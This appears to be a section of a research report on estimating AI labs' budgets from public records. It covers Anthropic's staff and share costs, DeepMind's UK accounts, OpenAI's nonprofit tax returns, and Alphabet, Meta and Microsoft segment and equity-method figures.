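The low estimate of OpenAI's 2025 spending on research compute is its reported cloud spending minus its $8.8 billion cost of revenue, and the high estimate is Epoch's projection of $9 billion. By these estimates, research's share of compute spending fell 18 to 28 percentage points from 2024. OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice because demand exceeded its expectations, much as Anthropic did a year later. Applying the 2024 share to the 2025 bill would have put research compute at $12 billion, at least a third too high.

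The Anthropic row for 2025 comes from Epoch AI, which took $4.1 billion for training from press reports and worked out $2.7 billion for serving from a reported gross margin of 40%. Anthropic later reported $7.33 billion for the year's compute in a filing, according to Business Standard, which is about $0.5 billion more than Epoch's total. Research's share was 56% if the extra $0.5 billion all went to serving, 63% if it all went to research, and in between if it was split.

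The 66% figures for OpenAI's forecast and Anthropic's first half of 2026 probably match by coincidence. Anthropic's figure includes the computing behind its cloud partners' sales and would be about 76% without it. OpenAI's figure counts only what the company calls training. The 2024 documents listed research compute separately, and if the 2026 projections did the same, the $440 billion excludes spending on some of the experiments that safety researchers and the rest of the lab depend on.

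## Estimating staff costs from headcount and pay data

After compute, the next large cost to estimate is pay. Anthropic's main expense headings mix pay with computing, so even someone with its prospectus in hand has to rebuild the staff bill:

staff cost = average headcount × yearly cash cost per person × length of the period in years + stock-based compensation recorded in the period

The cash cost per person is salary and bonus plus payroll costs, such as the employer's social security and pension contributions.

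### Counting employees

Anthropic had around 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gives about 940 for the end of 2024 and 5,300 for 30 September 2026. Multiplying the latest headcount by a year's pay overstates staff costs at a company growing this fast, because it counts pay for thousands of people from before they joined.

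Headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, Financial Express reported, so Anthropic had roughly 1,960 employees a year earlier. With steady percentage growth it would have had about 2,520 at the start of 2026. The average for the first nine months of the year, where ln is the natural logarithm, is then:

(5,300 − 2,520) ÷ ln(5,300 ÷ 2,520) = 3,740

Using 5,300 for the whole period would overstate the average headcount by 42%. If Anthropic had instead hired the same number of people every month, the average would be about 4,050.

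Published ratios can hide the same problem. Figures quoted by thezvi show that Anthropic's revenue per employee of $6.6 million is a full year's revenue divided by the headcount on the last day. Dividing by the year's average headcount gives more than $10 million.

Few labs publish a dated headcount, so outsiders often rely on numbers that companies give to reporters. These are rounded and go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported "more than 800 employees" some time after the March 2025 funding round, when Anthropic had already passed 940. At the company's recent growth rate, a three-month-old headcount is about 22% too low.

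Filings are more exact but can be even older. City AM's *Anthropic* noted that OpenAI's UK accounts for 2024 showed 55 employees, while the business was thought to employ around 100 by the time the article was written.

Counts from professional networks such as LinkedIn are more current, but they can be too high or too low. They include some former employees who never updated their profiles and some contractors who list the lab as their employer. They miss employees who have no profile, perhaps especially those doing sensitive work. As long as these habits don't change, network counts are therefore better for measuring a lab's growth than its size.

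### Sources of pay data

| Source | What it records | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| US work-visa wage filings | The salary an employer offers for a job it wants a foreign worker to fill | Usually leave out bonuses and shares, cover mostly technical jobs, and may not lead to a hire |
| Salary ranges in job adverts | The lowest and highest salary for an open post | Usually leave out shares, and the midpoint need not be the average |
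| Self-reported pay | What employees enter on sites such as Levels.fyi | Small samples of volunteers, who may value their shares at different prices |
| Accounts of a foreign subsidiary | The actual staff costs of one office | One country's staff, often a year or more late |

Visa filings and job adverts understate a lab's total pay, but they suit the formula above because it adds stock separately. Self-reported totals usually include stock already, so adding recorded stock-based compensation would count it twice.

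Anthropic's UK accounts for 2024 show how a lab's pay breaks down. City AM reported total staff costs of £24 million for 43 people, or almost £560,000 each. Wages were £12.3 million, share-based payments £9.6 million, social security £1.6 million and pensions £0.4 million. Share-based payments made up 40% of the total, and social security and pensions together added 16% to wages.

City AM reported that the number of employees rose from six to 43 during 2024. UK accounts normally give the average number of employees over the year, in which case £560,000 per person is right. If 43 was the number at the end of December, the average was nearer 25 and the cost per person nearer £980,000.

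### Three values for the same shares

Staff cost estimates most often go badly wrong on shares. Suppose Larch gives an engineer 40,000 shares worth $10 each, with a quarter earned in each of the next four years. Accounting rules generally fix the expense at the shares' value on the day of the grant, even if the price later changes.

| In $ thousand, except the share price | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
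|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price at the end of the year, $ | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Value granted | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Market value of the shares earned that year | 200 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Expense | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expense if the award also requires a listing, which happens in year 3 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 100 |

In year 3 the engineer earns shares worth $800,000, and Larch records an expense of $100,000. If the award depends on a listing, Larch records nothing for two years and then three years' expense at once. (US companies usually charge more of such an award to its early years, so the real charge in year 3 would be even larger.)

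Anthropic's figures differ much more than Larch's. On 30 June 2026, its employees and other holders had share options with a paper gain of $98.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK. Options give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.89 for these. Anthropic recorded an expense of $2.2 billion for all share awards in the first half of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The paper gain was about 45 times as large. Dividing it by Anthropic's roughly 4,100 employees gives $24 million each, but this reflects several years of rising share prices, not a year's pay.

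The paper gain on options also changes daily with the share price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* put the number of options at 1.77 billion. At the first-day closing price of $97.17, reported in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the gain on those options would be $167 billion. Six days later, on 25 November, the shares had fallen to $82.79, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. That price would cut the gain to $141 billion, though nobody's pay had changed.

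Anthropic has also set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new staff plan. These would be worth $244 billion at the later price, but they cost nothing until Anthropic grants them.

### Awards that waited for the listing

Anthropic also pays staff in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Employees earn most of them by working for four years, but the units also required Anthropic's share registration to take effect. Under accounting rules, Anthropic could not record the expense until a listing was probable, and NDTV Profit reported that the company had recorded nothing for these units by 30 June.

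If the listing had happened that day, Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion at once. A further $23.7 billion remained to be recorded over an average of about 2.1 years. Dividing the second figure by the period gives a rough yearly expense:

23.7 ÷ 2.1 = $11.3 billion

The registration took effect on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) expected the share sale to close two days later. At $11.3 billion a year, another $4.4 billion would have built up since June, making the first charge about $7 billion, excluding any newer grants. It will appear in the accounts for the fourth quarter of 2026, although the work it covers began much earlier.

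The missing expense also distorts comparisons between labs. OpenAI recorded $2.6 billion of stock-based compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Even if it had 10,000 employees, a made-up number that is probably too high, that rate would come to just over $1 million per employee per year.

Anthropic's expense for the same quarter has to come from its adjusted operating profit:

stock-based compensation = adjusted operating profit − operating profit − non-cash donations

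This works well for periods where the answer is known. In the first half of 2026, WGCU's adjusted profit of $1.6 billion and the operating loss of $693 million in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* differ by $2.3 billion. Taking away about $0.1 billion of donations leaves the $2.2 billion that Anthropic reported. For the first nine months, using CNN Chile's figures in billions of dollars:

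4.08 − (−1.26) − 2.1 = 3.24

Anthropic's third-quarter expense was therefore about $1.0 billion, well under half of OpenAI's. But if Anthropic had been recording its restricted stock units at $11.3 billion a year, its expense for the quarter would have been $2.8 billion higher, and larger than OpenAI's. OpenAI's leaked figure came with no explanation of how the company treats similar awards, so it is uncertain which company's expense was larger.

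### Anthropic's staff bill

CNN Chile puts Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 at $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute. Anthropic can therefore have recorded at most $15.7 billion for staff in that period.

| January to September 2026 | $bn |
|---|---|
| Operating expenses | 34.5 |
| Minus compute and infrastructure | −18.8 |
| Minus donation programme | −2.1 |
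| Ceiling on staff costs | 13.6 |
| Minus estimated partner fees and marketing | −6.3 |
| Tighter ceiling | 7.3 |

The staff cost estimate excludes the donations because the money goes to charities. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treated them as a cost to shareholders. An analyst who considers matching employees' gifts a staff benefit could include them.

The tighter ceiling, $6.3 billion, is less certain. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The table applies the difference, 19% of revenue, to all nine months. If marketing includes the pay of marketing staff, this ceiling is too low, so only the $13.6 billion is a true upper limit.

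For cash pay, the UK accounts offer a starting point. Wages of £286,000 per person in 2024 were worth about $370,000, and payroll costs of 16% bring that to about $430,000. Applying this to the average headcount for nine months gives, in billions of dollars:

cash cost: 3,740 × 0.00043 × 0.75 = 1.2

staff cost: 1.2 + 3.24 = 4.4

Anthropic's recorded staff bill for the period was therefore about $4.4 billion, or 13% of operating expenses. The weakest input is the $430,000, which comes from 43 people in Britain two years earlier. US payroll taxes take a smaller share of high salaries than British ones do, but US employers pay more for health insurance. Using any figure from $250,000 to $600,000 instead, and allowing for the higher average headcount, gives a total of $3.9 billion to $5.1 billion. The range is fairly narrow because stock-based compensation, which comes from the accounts, makes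 up nearly three-quarters of the total.

The ceiling is a weak check, because even under the tighter limit of $7.3 billion, the average cash cost per person could still be over $1.4 million a year.

A bigger problem is that the accounts leave out some stock units. If all $2.9 billion of these unrecorded units had related to work done in 2026, and another $2.8 billion had built up in the third quarter, the nine months of work would have cost about $10 billion. That is more than the tighter ceiling, which limits only the expenses Anthropic recorded. A budget estimate should give both the recorded expense and the value of what employees earned, since a reader may want either.

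Business Standard reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, of which $7.33 billion was compute. That left $5.32 billion, but $1.5 billion of it went on the settlement with authors, so staff costs were no more than $3.8 billion.

### Star researchers, share sales and contractors

A few exceptional packages can distort an average. Suppose that, of Anthropic's average headcount of 3,740, ten people each cost $50 million a year and everyone else cost $430,000 in cash. The ten would raise the average by about $130,000, or 31%, without changing the median. Visa filings and job adverts would probably miss these packages, so an estimate built from those sources would be too low for the whole company. An average taken from the accounts would be too high for a team that includes none of the ten.

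Money that employees make by selling shares is not pay either. Anthropic's seven founders sold shares worth $1.96 billion in the listing, IBTimes UK reported. Counting that as pay would add $370,000 to the average across 5,300 employees, but the money came from the buyers of the shares, and Anthropic recorded no expense for it.

In April, current and former employees and other holders sold $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each through a tender offer, an organised sale at a set price. The total is more than twice the stock-based compensation for the whole half-year, and mostly reflects work from earlier years. When the company buys the shares itself, as The Decoder reported for the 2025 sale, the purchase uses cash and belongs in an estimate of cash burn, but adding the full price to that year's staff costs would still be wrong.

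Contractors cost money but don't appear in an employee count, so an estimate based on headcount leaves them out. Some of them may appear in stock-based compensation, since Anthropic grants stock units to "other service providers", according to NDTV Profit. Data labellers, who write and grade examples for training, mostly work through outside firms. If 10,000 of them worked 20 hours a week at a cost of $50 an hour, nine months would cost $390 million, about a third of the estimated cash pay of Anthropic's own staff.

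Those labelling numbers are invented, but the accounts set an upper limit on the real cost. Subtracting the $4.4 billion staff estimate from the tighter ceiling leaves $2.9 billion for contractors, labelling, licensed text, lawyers, offices and everything else. Labelling can't have cost more than that unless the staff estimate or the allowance for partner fees is too high.

### Staff costs compared with compute

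The table repeats the staff estimate for earlier periods, with the same cash cost of $430,000 a year per person throughout.

| Period | Average headcount | Cash pay, $bn | Stock-based compensation, $bn | Compute, $bn | Staff cost as a share of compute cost | Compute per employee, $m a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1,210 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 2.33 | 23% | 3.8 |
| All of 2025 | 1,600 | 0.69 | 1.2 | 7.33 | 26% | 4.6 |
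| First half of 2026 | 3,260 | 0.70 | 2.2 | 8.95 | 32% | 5.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4,690 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 9.86 | 16% | 8.4 |

By Cottier and colleagues' estimates, research staff for four older models cost roughly half as much as the hardware or more. Anthropic's ratio is lower, even with its sales staff and lawyers included.

The ratio of staff costs to compute costs rose until the middle of 2026 because stock-based compensation grew faster than compute spending. It then halved in one quarter, almost entirely because of the $5 billion purchase of short-term capacity. Without that purchase, staff would have cost 32% as much as compute, the same as in the first half.

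Staff costs will probably rise relative to compute costs in the fourth quarter. If compute stays near $10 billion and the delayed stock units add $7 billion, staff costs could reach about 90% of compute costs, even if Anthropic doesn't change how it divides its resources between people and machines. Compute spending per employee is a better guide to that division because share accounting doesn't affect it. It more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, partly because compute prices rose.

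## Using DeepMind's UK accounts and OpenAI's nonprofit tax returns

Outsiders can follow DeepMind's and OpenAI's costs over many years through official records. DeepMind's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, files yearly accounts at Companies House, the UK company register. OpenAI began as a charity, and most large US charities file a public yearly tax return called Form 990. Around 2016 each lab's filings covered most of the lab, but neither set does today.

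### DeepMind's accounts from 2016 to 2024

Turnover in the table is what DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies, mainly for research. "Other expenses" are administrative expenses minus staff and related costs. The figures from 2021 onwards come from DeepMind's accounts, ending with the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

| £ million | Turnover | Administrative expenses | Staff and related costs | Other expenses | Profit or loss |
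|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 164 | 105 | 59 | |
| 2017 | 54 | 334 | 200 | 134 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | about 573 | 398 | about 175 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | about 742 | 468 | about 274 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | about 782 | probably 473 | about 309 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 969 | 284 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 595 | 415 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 826 | 564 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 1,012 | 102 | 174 |

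The expenses for 2018 to 2020 are estimates from the two numbers that news reports usually give, turnover and the year's result. BNN Bloomberg reported turnover of £102.8 million and a loss of £470.2 million for 2018:

expenses ≈ turnover + loss

102.8 + 470.2 = 573

This shortcut isn't exact because the loss also includes interest and tax. The shortcut overstates expenses by 1% to 7% in the five years for which the table has both an exact expense figure and a result.

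Staff costs before 2021 also come from press reports. The 2016 figure is from eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018), and the 2017 figure is from Business Insider. For 2019, The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* gives £468 million, while ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gives £473 million. ITPro was writing about the 2020 accounts, so the table lists its figure under 2020, but that is a guess.

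The staff line includes shares as well as salaries, and eFinancialCareers noted that it also included pensions and travel. Its 39% fall in 2022 therefore does not necessarily mean that two-fifths of the researchers left. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) lists stock-based compensation and related charges among the staff costs that fell. Alphabet's share price dropped by more than a third in 2022, which may have reduced what the group charged DeepMind for shares.

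### The price Alphabet pays for DeepMind's research

DeepMind's turnover more than tripled in 2020, while its expenses rose by only about 5%. ITPro reported that DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump. DeepMind's customers are other Alphabet companies, so Alphabet can decide how much income DeepMind has by setting the prices they pay. Tax authorities expect these transfer prices to resemble what unrelated companies would agree to.

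DeepMind sets its fee by adding a margin to its expenses, according to DeepMind's accounting policies. An outsider can estimate the margin:

margin = turnover ÷ expenses − 1

1,080.7 ÷ 1,009.6 − 1 = 7.0% for 2022

The same calculation gives 8.9% for 2021, 9.8% for 2023 and 18.9% for 2024. The margin nearly doubled in 2024 as turnover fell by 13% and expenses fell by 20%. The reason isn't in the accounts. DeepMind may have changed the rate, applied it to different costs, or corrected an earlier year's fee. The £174 million profit also depends on the group's pricing, so it doesn't mean that DeepMind's research earned more from outside customers than it cost.

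Expenses are therefore the better starting point for a budget, although a tax credit may make them understate spending. Britain pays companies a research and development expenditure credit, worth 20% of qualifying costs in 2024 before tax, or £200 million on £1 billion of costs. In its accounts, DeepMind mentions the credit as a source of uncertainty but gives no amount. Some companies subtract the credit from their expenses, and if DeepMind does so, it spent more than the £1,114 million it reported. The £90 million of corporation tax it was waiting to receive at the end of 2024 doesn't show the size of the credit, because it may include other refunds or amounts from earlier years.

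### The £1.1 billion loan

Before 2020, DeepMind's fees didn't cover its costs, and Alphabet lent it money to make up the difference. At the end of 2018 DeepMind owed £1.04 billion due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner, according to BNN Bloomberg. In 2019 Google's Irish unit waived repayment of the loan and its interest, £1.1 billion in total, as reported in BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020).

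The £1.1 billion loan waived in 2019 had paid for costs that DeepMind was already recording as expenses, so the waiver wasn't extra spending that year. DeepMind's losses from 2017 to 2019 add up to £1.25 billion. Adding the waiver to the 2019 expenses would give £1.86 billion, two and a half times the right figure. The waiver also didn't reduce the reported loss, because DeepMind's accounting policy puts a debt waived by the parent company straight into equity as a capital contribution. The accounts still show £1,114.8 million there.

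### Costs that fall on other Alphabet companies

DeepMind Technologies owns almost no computers. Its information technology equipment cost £709,000 in total, and by the end of 2024 the company had written off all of it. DeepMind also reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, including heating. At 1,275 watts per H100 chip and an overhead of 1.14, the figures used earlier to turn power into chips, that is enough for:

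7,400,000 ÷ 8,760 ÷ (1.275 × 1.14) = 581 chips

DeepMind must therefore train its models on machines elsewhere in Alphabet. The cost appears in the UK accounts only if another Alphabet company charges DeepMind for it, which accountants call a recharge. Some of this cost did appear in earlier years, and DeepMind gave technical infrastructure as one reason its expenses doubled in 2017.

Other expenses then fell from £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. DeepMind attributed the fall in its total expenses to lower recharges from the group. Another Alphabet company probably stopped charging DeepMind for computing. Google is unlikely to have cut the lab's computing by four-fifths while competing with OpenAI.

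Even if all £102 million (about $130 million) had gone on compute, it would have paid for only about 15,000 H100-equivalents for the year, at $1 an hour each. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million at the end of 2025. Unless its stock grew about a hundredfold in little more than a year, the UK accounts leave out most of its compute.

The accounts give no staff numbers, because other Alphabet companies employ everyone who works for DeepMind Technologies and recharge the cost. The Standard reported that DeepMind had around 1,000 employees worldwide when the 2019 accounts came out. Dividing £468 million by 1,000 gives £468,000 each, but this compares a British company's 2019 costs with a worldwide headcount from late 2020. City AM reported that headcount at Google's main UK subsidiary fell from 7,422 to 7,029 in 2024, but didn't say how many of those employees worked for DeepMind.

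The gap between the UK company and the lab widened in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California, to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) described the merger as having "no impact on the operations of the company". That can be true even though the lab had grown considerably, because former Brain researchers in California could stay on Google's American payroll. Their costs would then appear only in Alphabet's consolidated accounts.

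The UK accounts are still useful for their figure for staff costs, which rose by 22% in 2024 to just over £1 billion. This is good evidence that Google DeepMind's staff cost at least that much, provided the recharges reflect what the other companies paid. We can't infer the lab's total budget from it.

### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI's early returns had none of these problems, because the charity employed the researchers and paid for the computing itself. Five parts of the return are useful for estimating a budget.

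| Part of Form 990 | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Part III | The charity's mission and the cost of its three largest programmes |
| Part VII | Pay of directors, officers and the best-paid staff, and payments to the largest contractors |
| Part IX | Expenses by type, such as salaries and information technology |
| Schedule I | Grants to organisations in the United States |
| Schedule R | Related companies and dealings with them |

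OpenAI spent about $11 million in 2016, its first full year, including more than $7 million on pay and benefits for its 52 employees. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that the nonprofit's tax return showed more than $1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $800,000 for Ian Goodfellow and $425,000 for Pieter Abbeel. These three researchers accounted for roughly two-fifths of spending on pay and benefits, enough to distort any average of staff pay.

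Their pay is also hard to convert into a yearly rate. Abbeel's $425,000 covered only seven months, because he joined in June, and it included a one-time signing bonus. Scaling the full amount to twelve months gives about $730,000, which is too high because it scales up the bonus as well.

In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of around $30 million. DeepMind's UK company spent £334 million that year, roughly 14 times OpenAI's total. Compute made up 54% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, about twice its share at OpenAI in 2017.

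OpenAI's cloud figure is what the computing cost OpenAI, not its market value. If a supplier gives a charity free or discounted machines, the charity's research looks cheaper than it was. This matters when comparing OpenAI's early years with those of a company paying full price.

### After the for-profit company took over

OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019 and moved most of its staff and work there. The company raised money from investors and paid for the research, and its tax returns were confidential. The nonprofit still controlled the company and filed Form 990, but that return no longer showed the lab's budget.

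By 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, its nonprofit was reporting income of only about $45,000. *The Information* reported that OpenAI as a whole lost around $540 million that year, so the nonprofit's tax return left out almost all of the lab's spending.

The pay reported for named people also became less informative. The return for 2023 put Sam Altman's pay at $76,001. Filers must also report pay from related companies on Form 990, so separate pay from the company wouldn't by itself explain the low figure. But the charity no longer had to list most of OpenAI's highly paid researchers, because they worked for the company. The form's main pay columns are also based on what employers report on workers' tax forms, so they can leave out a stake in the company that an employee hasn't yet turned into taxable income.

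In 2024 OpenAI said its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or around $135 million in all. That is slightly more than one day of the cash burn OpenAI expected in 2026, which was $45 billion for the year, or about $123 million a day.

### What the OpenAI Foundation's returns can show

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth around $130 billion. The Foundation's tax returns can show how it values that stake, what it pays its own staff and which American organisations receive its grants, but they won't show what OpenAI Group spends on chips, researchers or training runs.

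A rise in the stake's value, like the revaluation of Anthropic's notes, is not spending on AI. The Foundation's plan to spend $25 billion on health and making society more resilient to AI is closer to a budget, but it has no fixed timetable, and most of the money will probably go to outside organisations.

Suppose the Foundation gives $100 million to university safety researchers. An estimate of OpenAI Group's safety spending should exclude that grant. A combined estimate for the company and the Foundation can include it, but total spending should then include everything the Foundation spends. Otherwise, the estimate would overstate safety's share.

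### Whether either record isolates safety

DeepMind's accounts have no line for safety and don't break down expenses by research project. The nearest item is academic donations and sponsorships, which were £14.4 million (1.0% of expenses) in 2023 and £3.9 million (0.4%) in 2024. DeepMind doesn't list the recipients. Even if all the money went to outside safety research, these figures wouldn't include spending on DeepMind's own safety teams.

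Form 990 has no standard line for safety either. Part IX separates salaries from rent, and programme costs from management and fundraising, but it doesn't distinguish alignment researchers' salaries from those of other staff. Part III is more promising, but it shows the cost of safety research only if the charity reports that research as its own programme instead of grouping it with other AI research.

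Grants are easier to identify but harder to classify. In 2023 OpenAI's charity offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI systems should behave. That $1 million might count as policy work under the broad definition, but it wouldn't count under the narrow one. OpenAI also received $30 million over three years from 2017 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about risks from advanced AI. The grant was for general support, so the donor's motive isn't evidence that OpenAI spent it all on safety.

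Mission statements are even weaker evidence. DeepMind's accounts for 2022 said its mission was to "solve intelligence", and the next year's accounts changed this to building AI "responsibly". OpenAI, by contrast, dropped the word "safely" from its reference to AI that "safely benefits humanity" between its returns for 2023 and 2024. Neither change came with a figure for safety spending, so neither is a reason to revise an estimate.

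OpenAI's early tax returns show total expenses of about $11 million in 2016 and about $30 million in 2017, so it can't have spent more than that on safety in those years. Since 2019, the charity's returns haven't provided an upper limit for the lab as a whole.

### Subsidiaries of other labs

A local subsidiary's accounts can set a similar limit for one office. Anthropic's UK company spent £24 million on staff in 2024, so it can't have spent more than that on its safety researchers' pay. This limit is loose if most of the office worked on something else, and it excludes the compute the safety researchers used. UK companies of this size normally have to divide their staff into categories, but a "research" category would still cover both safety and capability work.

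DeepMind's accounts suggest two checks on any such figure. The first is whether the subsidiary employs its own staff, because a company with no employees can still report high staff costs. The second is how it earns its income. If a subsidiary charges its parent cost plus 8% and reports turnover of £27 million, its costs were about £25 million (27 ÷ 1.08), and adding them to the parent's consolidated expenses would count them twice.

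All these records come out months after the year they cover. A private UK company has nine months after its financial year ends to file accounts, and Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* gave 30 September 2025 as the deadline for the 2024 accounts. The same rule made the 2025 accounts due by the end of September 2026, so anyone extending the table can check the register for them. Charities whose year ends in December have until mid-May to file Form 990, or mid-November with an extension.

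A yearly total describes spending around the middle of the year, so the delay is longer than the filing deadline suggests. At the UK deadline, that midpoint is 15 months old. Anthropic's compute bill grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. At that pace, a lab's spending would grow more than fivefold in 15 months, and a newly filed figure would be less than a fifth of its current spending.

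## Separating AI lab spending from the accounts of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The costs missing from DeepMind's UK accounts must appear somewhere in Alphabet's group accounts. Listed US companies report results by segment, meaning a part of the business that top managers review separately. No segment at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX matches a lab, although SpaceX's AI segment comes close, so outsiders can't look up a lab's costs directly. Microsoft's accounts are useful for a different reason, which is that Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and records part of its losses.

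### Alphabet's line for shared AI research

Alphabet has three segments: Google Services (mainly search, YouTube and advertising), Google Cloud, and Other Bets, which includes the robotaxi company Waymo. It puts costs that belong to none of them under "Alphabet-level activities". According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, these include shared AI research and the development of its general AI models. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet said it had centralised work on the frontier models that serve its businesses and reports it on the same line.

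The amounts come from Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*:

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss of Alphabet-level activities | 9.19 | 10.54 | 16.76 |
| Plus gain on currency hedging | 0.24 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| Costs | 9.42 | 10.75 | 16.63 |

Alphabet uses hedging contracts to protect its revenue from exchange-rate changes, and it doesn't assign the gains or losses to any segment. These gains and losses affect the operating loss on this line but are unrelated to research, so the table removes them.

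The line, formerly called "Corporate Costs, Unallocated", still includes head-office costs such as finance and legal staff, some fines and settlements, philanthropy and redundancy payments. The $16.6 billion is therefore an upper limit on spending on shared AI research in 2025.

The growth of the line gives a lower limit. Costs rose by $5.9 billion in 2025, so:

AI research in 2025 = AI research in 2024 + 5.9 − rise in other costs

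AI research must have cost at least $5.9 billion unless the other costs rose by more than Alphabet spent on AI research in all of 2024. Such a rise is unlikely, since the staff in DeepMind's UK accounts alone cost about $1.3 billion that year. If Alphabet moved a team into the lab from Google Services during 2025, the lab would appear to have grown faster than it did, but the $5.9 billion minimum would still hold because the team's pay was a real cost of the lab.

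DeepMind's compute is harder to find. The line combines computing costs with researchers' pay. Alphabet also charges its segments for the infrastructure they use, so the cost of running Gemini, DeepMind's main model, for search users or cloud customers probably falls under Google Services or Google Cloud. Alphabet doesn't use asset information to evaluate its segments, so there is no list of chips by segment.

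Even with chip estimates, the $16.6 billion line is consistent with a wide range of splits between computing, pay and head-office costs. At $1 per H100-equivalent hour, Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's chips at the end of 2025 implies a cost of $8.8 billion to $22.3 billion a year. That range includes the cost of serving users, and DeepMind probably had fewer chips earlier in 2025.

Alphabet's quarterly report of 28 October 2026 discloses large commitments but little about DeepMind. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started. The contracts cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Alphabet also guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which it would have to pay only if those companies' tenants or other partners failed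 to.

### Meta's research expense covers the whole company

Meta's segments are Family of Apps, which includes Facebook and Instagram, and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. Its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is not a segment.

Meta's research and development expense doesn't measure the lab's spending either. It includes the work of engineers who improve the system that picks Instagram videos as well as that of researchers training a frontier model, and both groups may use the same kinds of chips. In *Meta postQ*, Sharma and Kyal (2026) credited AI with increasing engagement and improving ad targeting, which Meta would have reason to pay for even without a frontier lab. They also linked the widening losses at Reality Labs partly to spending on AI, so an analyst can't assume that all of Meta's AI work belongs to Family of Apps.

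In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) forecast total expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for the year, including $2.4 billion of legal charges. Subtracting those charges from the top of the range leaves $166.6 billion, which is a safe upper limit on its AI lab spending but too high to be of much use.

Meta's finance chief said compute would be the biggest driver of expense growth in 2026, followed by pay for AI specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. That growth is for the whole company, so an estimate that assigned all of it to the AI lab would include spending on the computers that choose advertisements.

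A chip count gives a narrower range but relies on an outside model. If each chip costs its owner $0.67 to $0.93 an hour, Epoch AI's range for the lab's chips at the end of 2025 implies $3.6 billion to $13.3 billion for a year's use. This excludes staff and any chips the lab has added since.

### Working back from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's loss

An investor with significant influence over a company, but not control, usually applies the equity method. Each quarter it adds its share of the company's profit to its own income, or subtracts its share of the loss. Outsiders can reverse the calculation:

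company's loss = investor's recorded loss ÷ investor's share

For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported net income of $27.7 billion, after a $3.086 billion reduction from its investment in OpenAI. Dividing that reduction by a 27% stake gives an OpenAI loss of $11.4 billion, close to the $11.5 billion in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI*, from heise online, also cites a 27% stake but estimates a loss of up to $12.1 billion.

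Both numbers in the division need correcting. The $3.086 billion is the after-tax reduction in Microsoft's net income, which is smaller than Microsoft's share of OpenAI's loss because the loss lowered its tax bill. That share was $4.1 billion before tax, the figure an analyst asked about on Microsoft's earnings call, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*. Microsoft's tax saving doesn't reduce OpenAI's loss, so the calculation should start from $4.1 billion.

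The 27% stake dates from OpenAI's restructuring in late October, after the quarter ended. When Microsoft announced the deal, it said its earlier stake was 32.5%, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. The table shows OpenAI's implied loss for each combination.

| Loss recorded by Microsoft | With a 27% share | With a 32.5% share |
|---|---|---|
| $3.09 billion, after tax | $11.4 billion | $9.5 billion |
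| $4.1 billion, before tax | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

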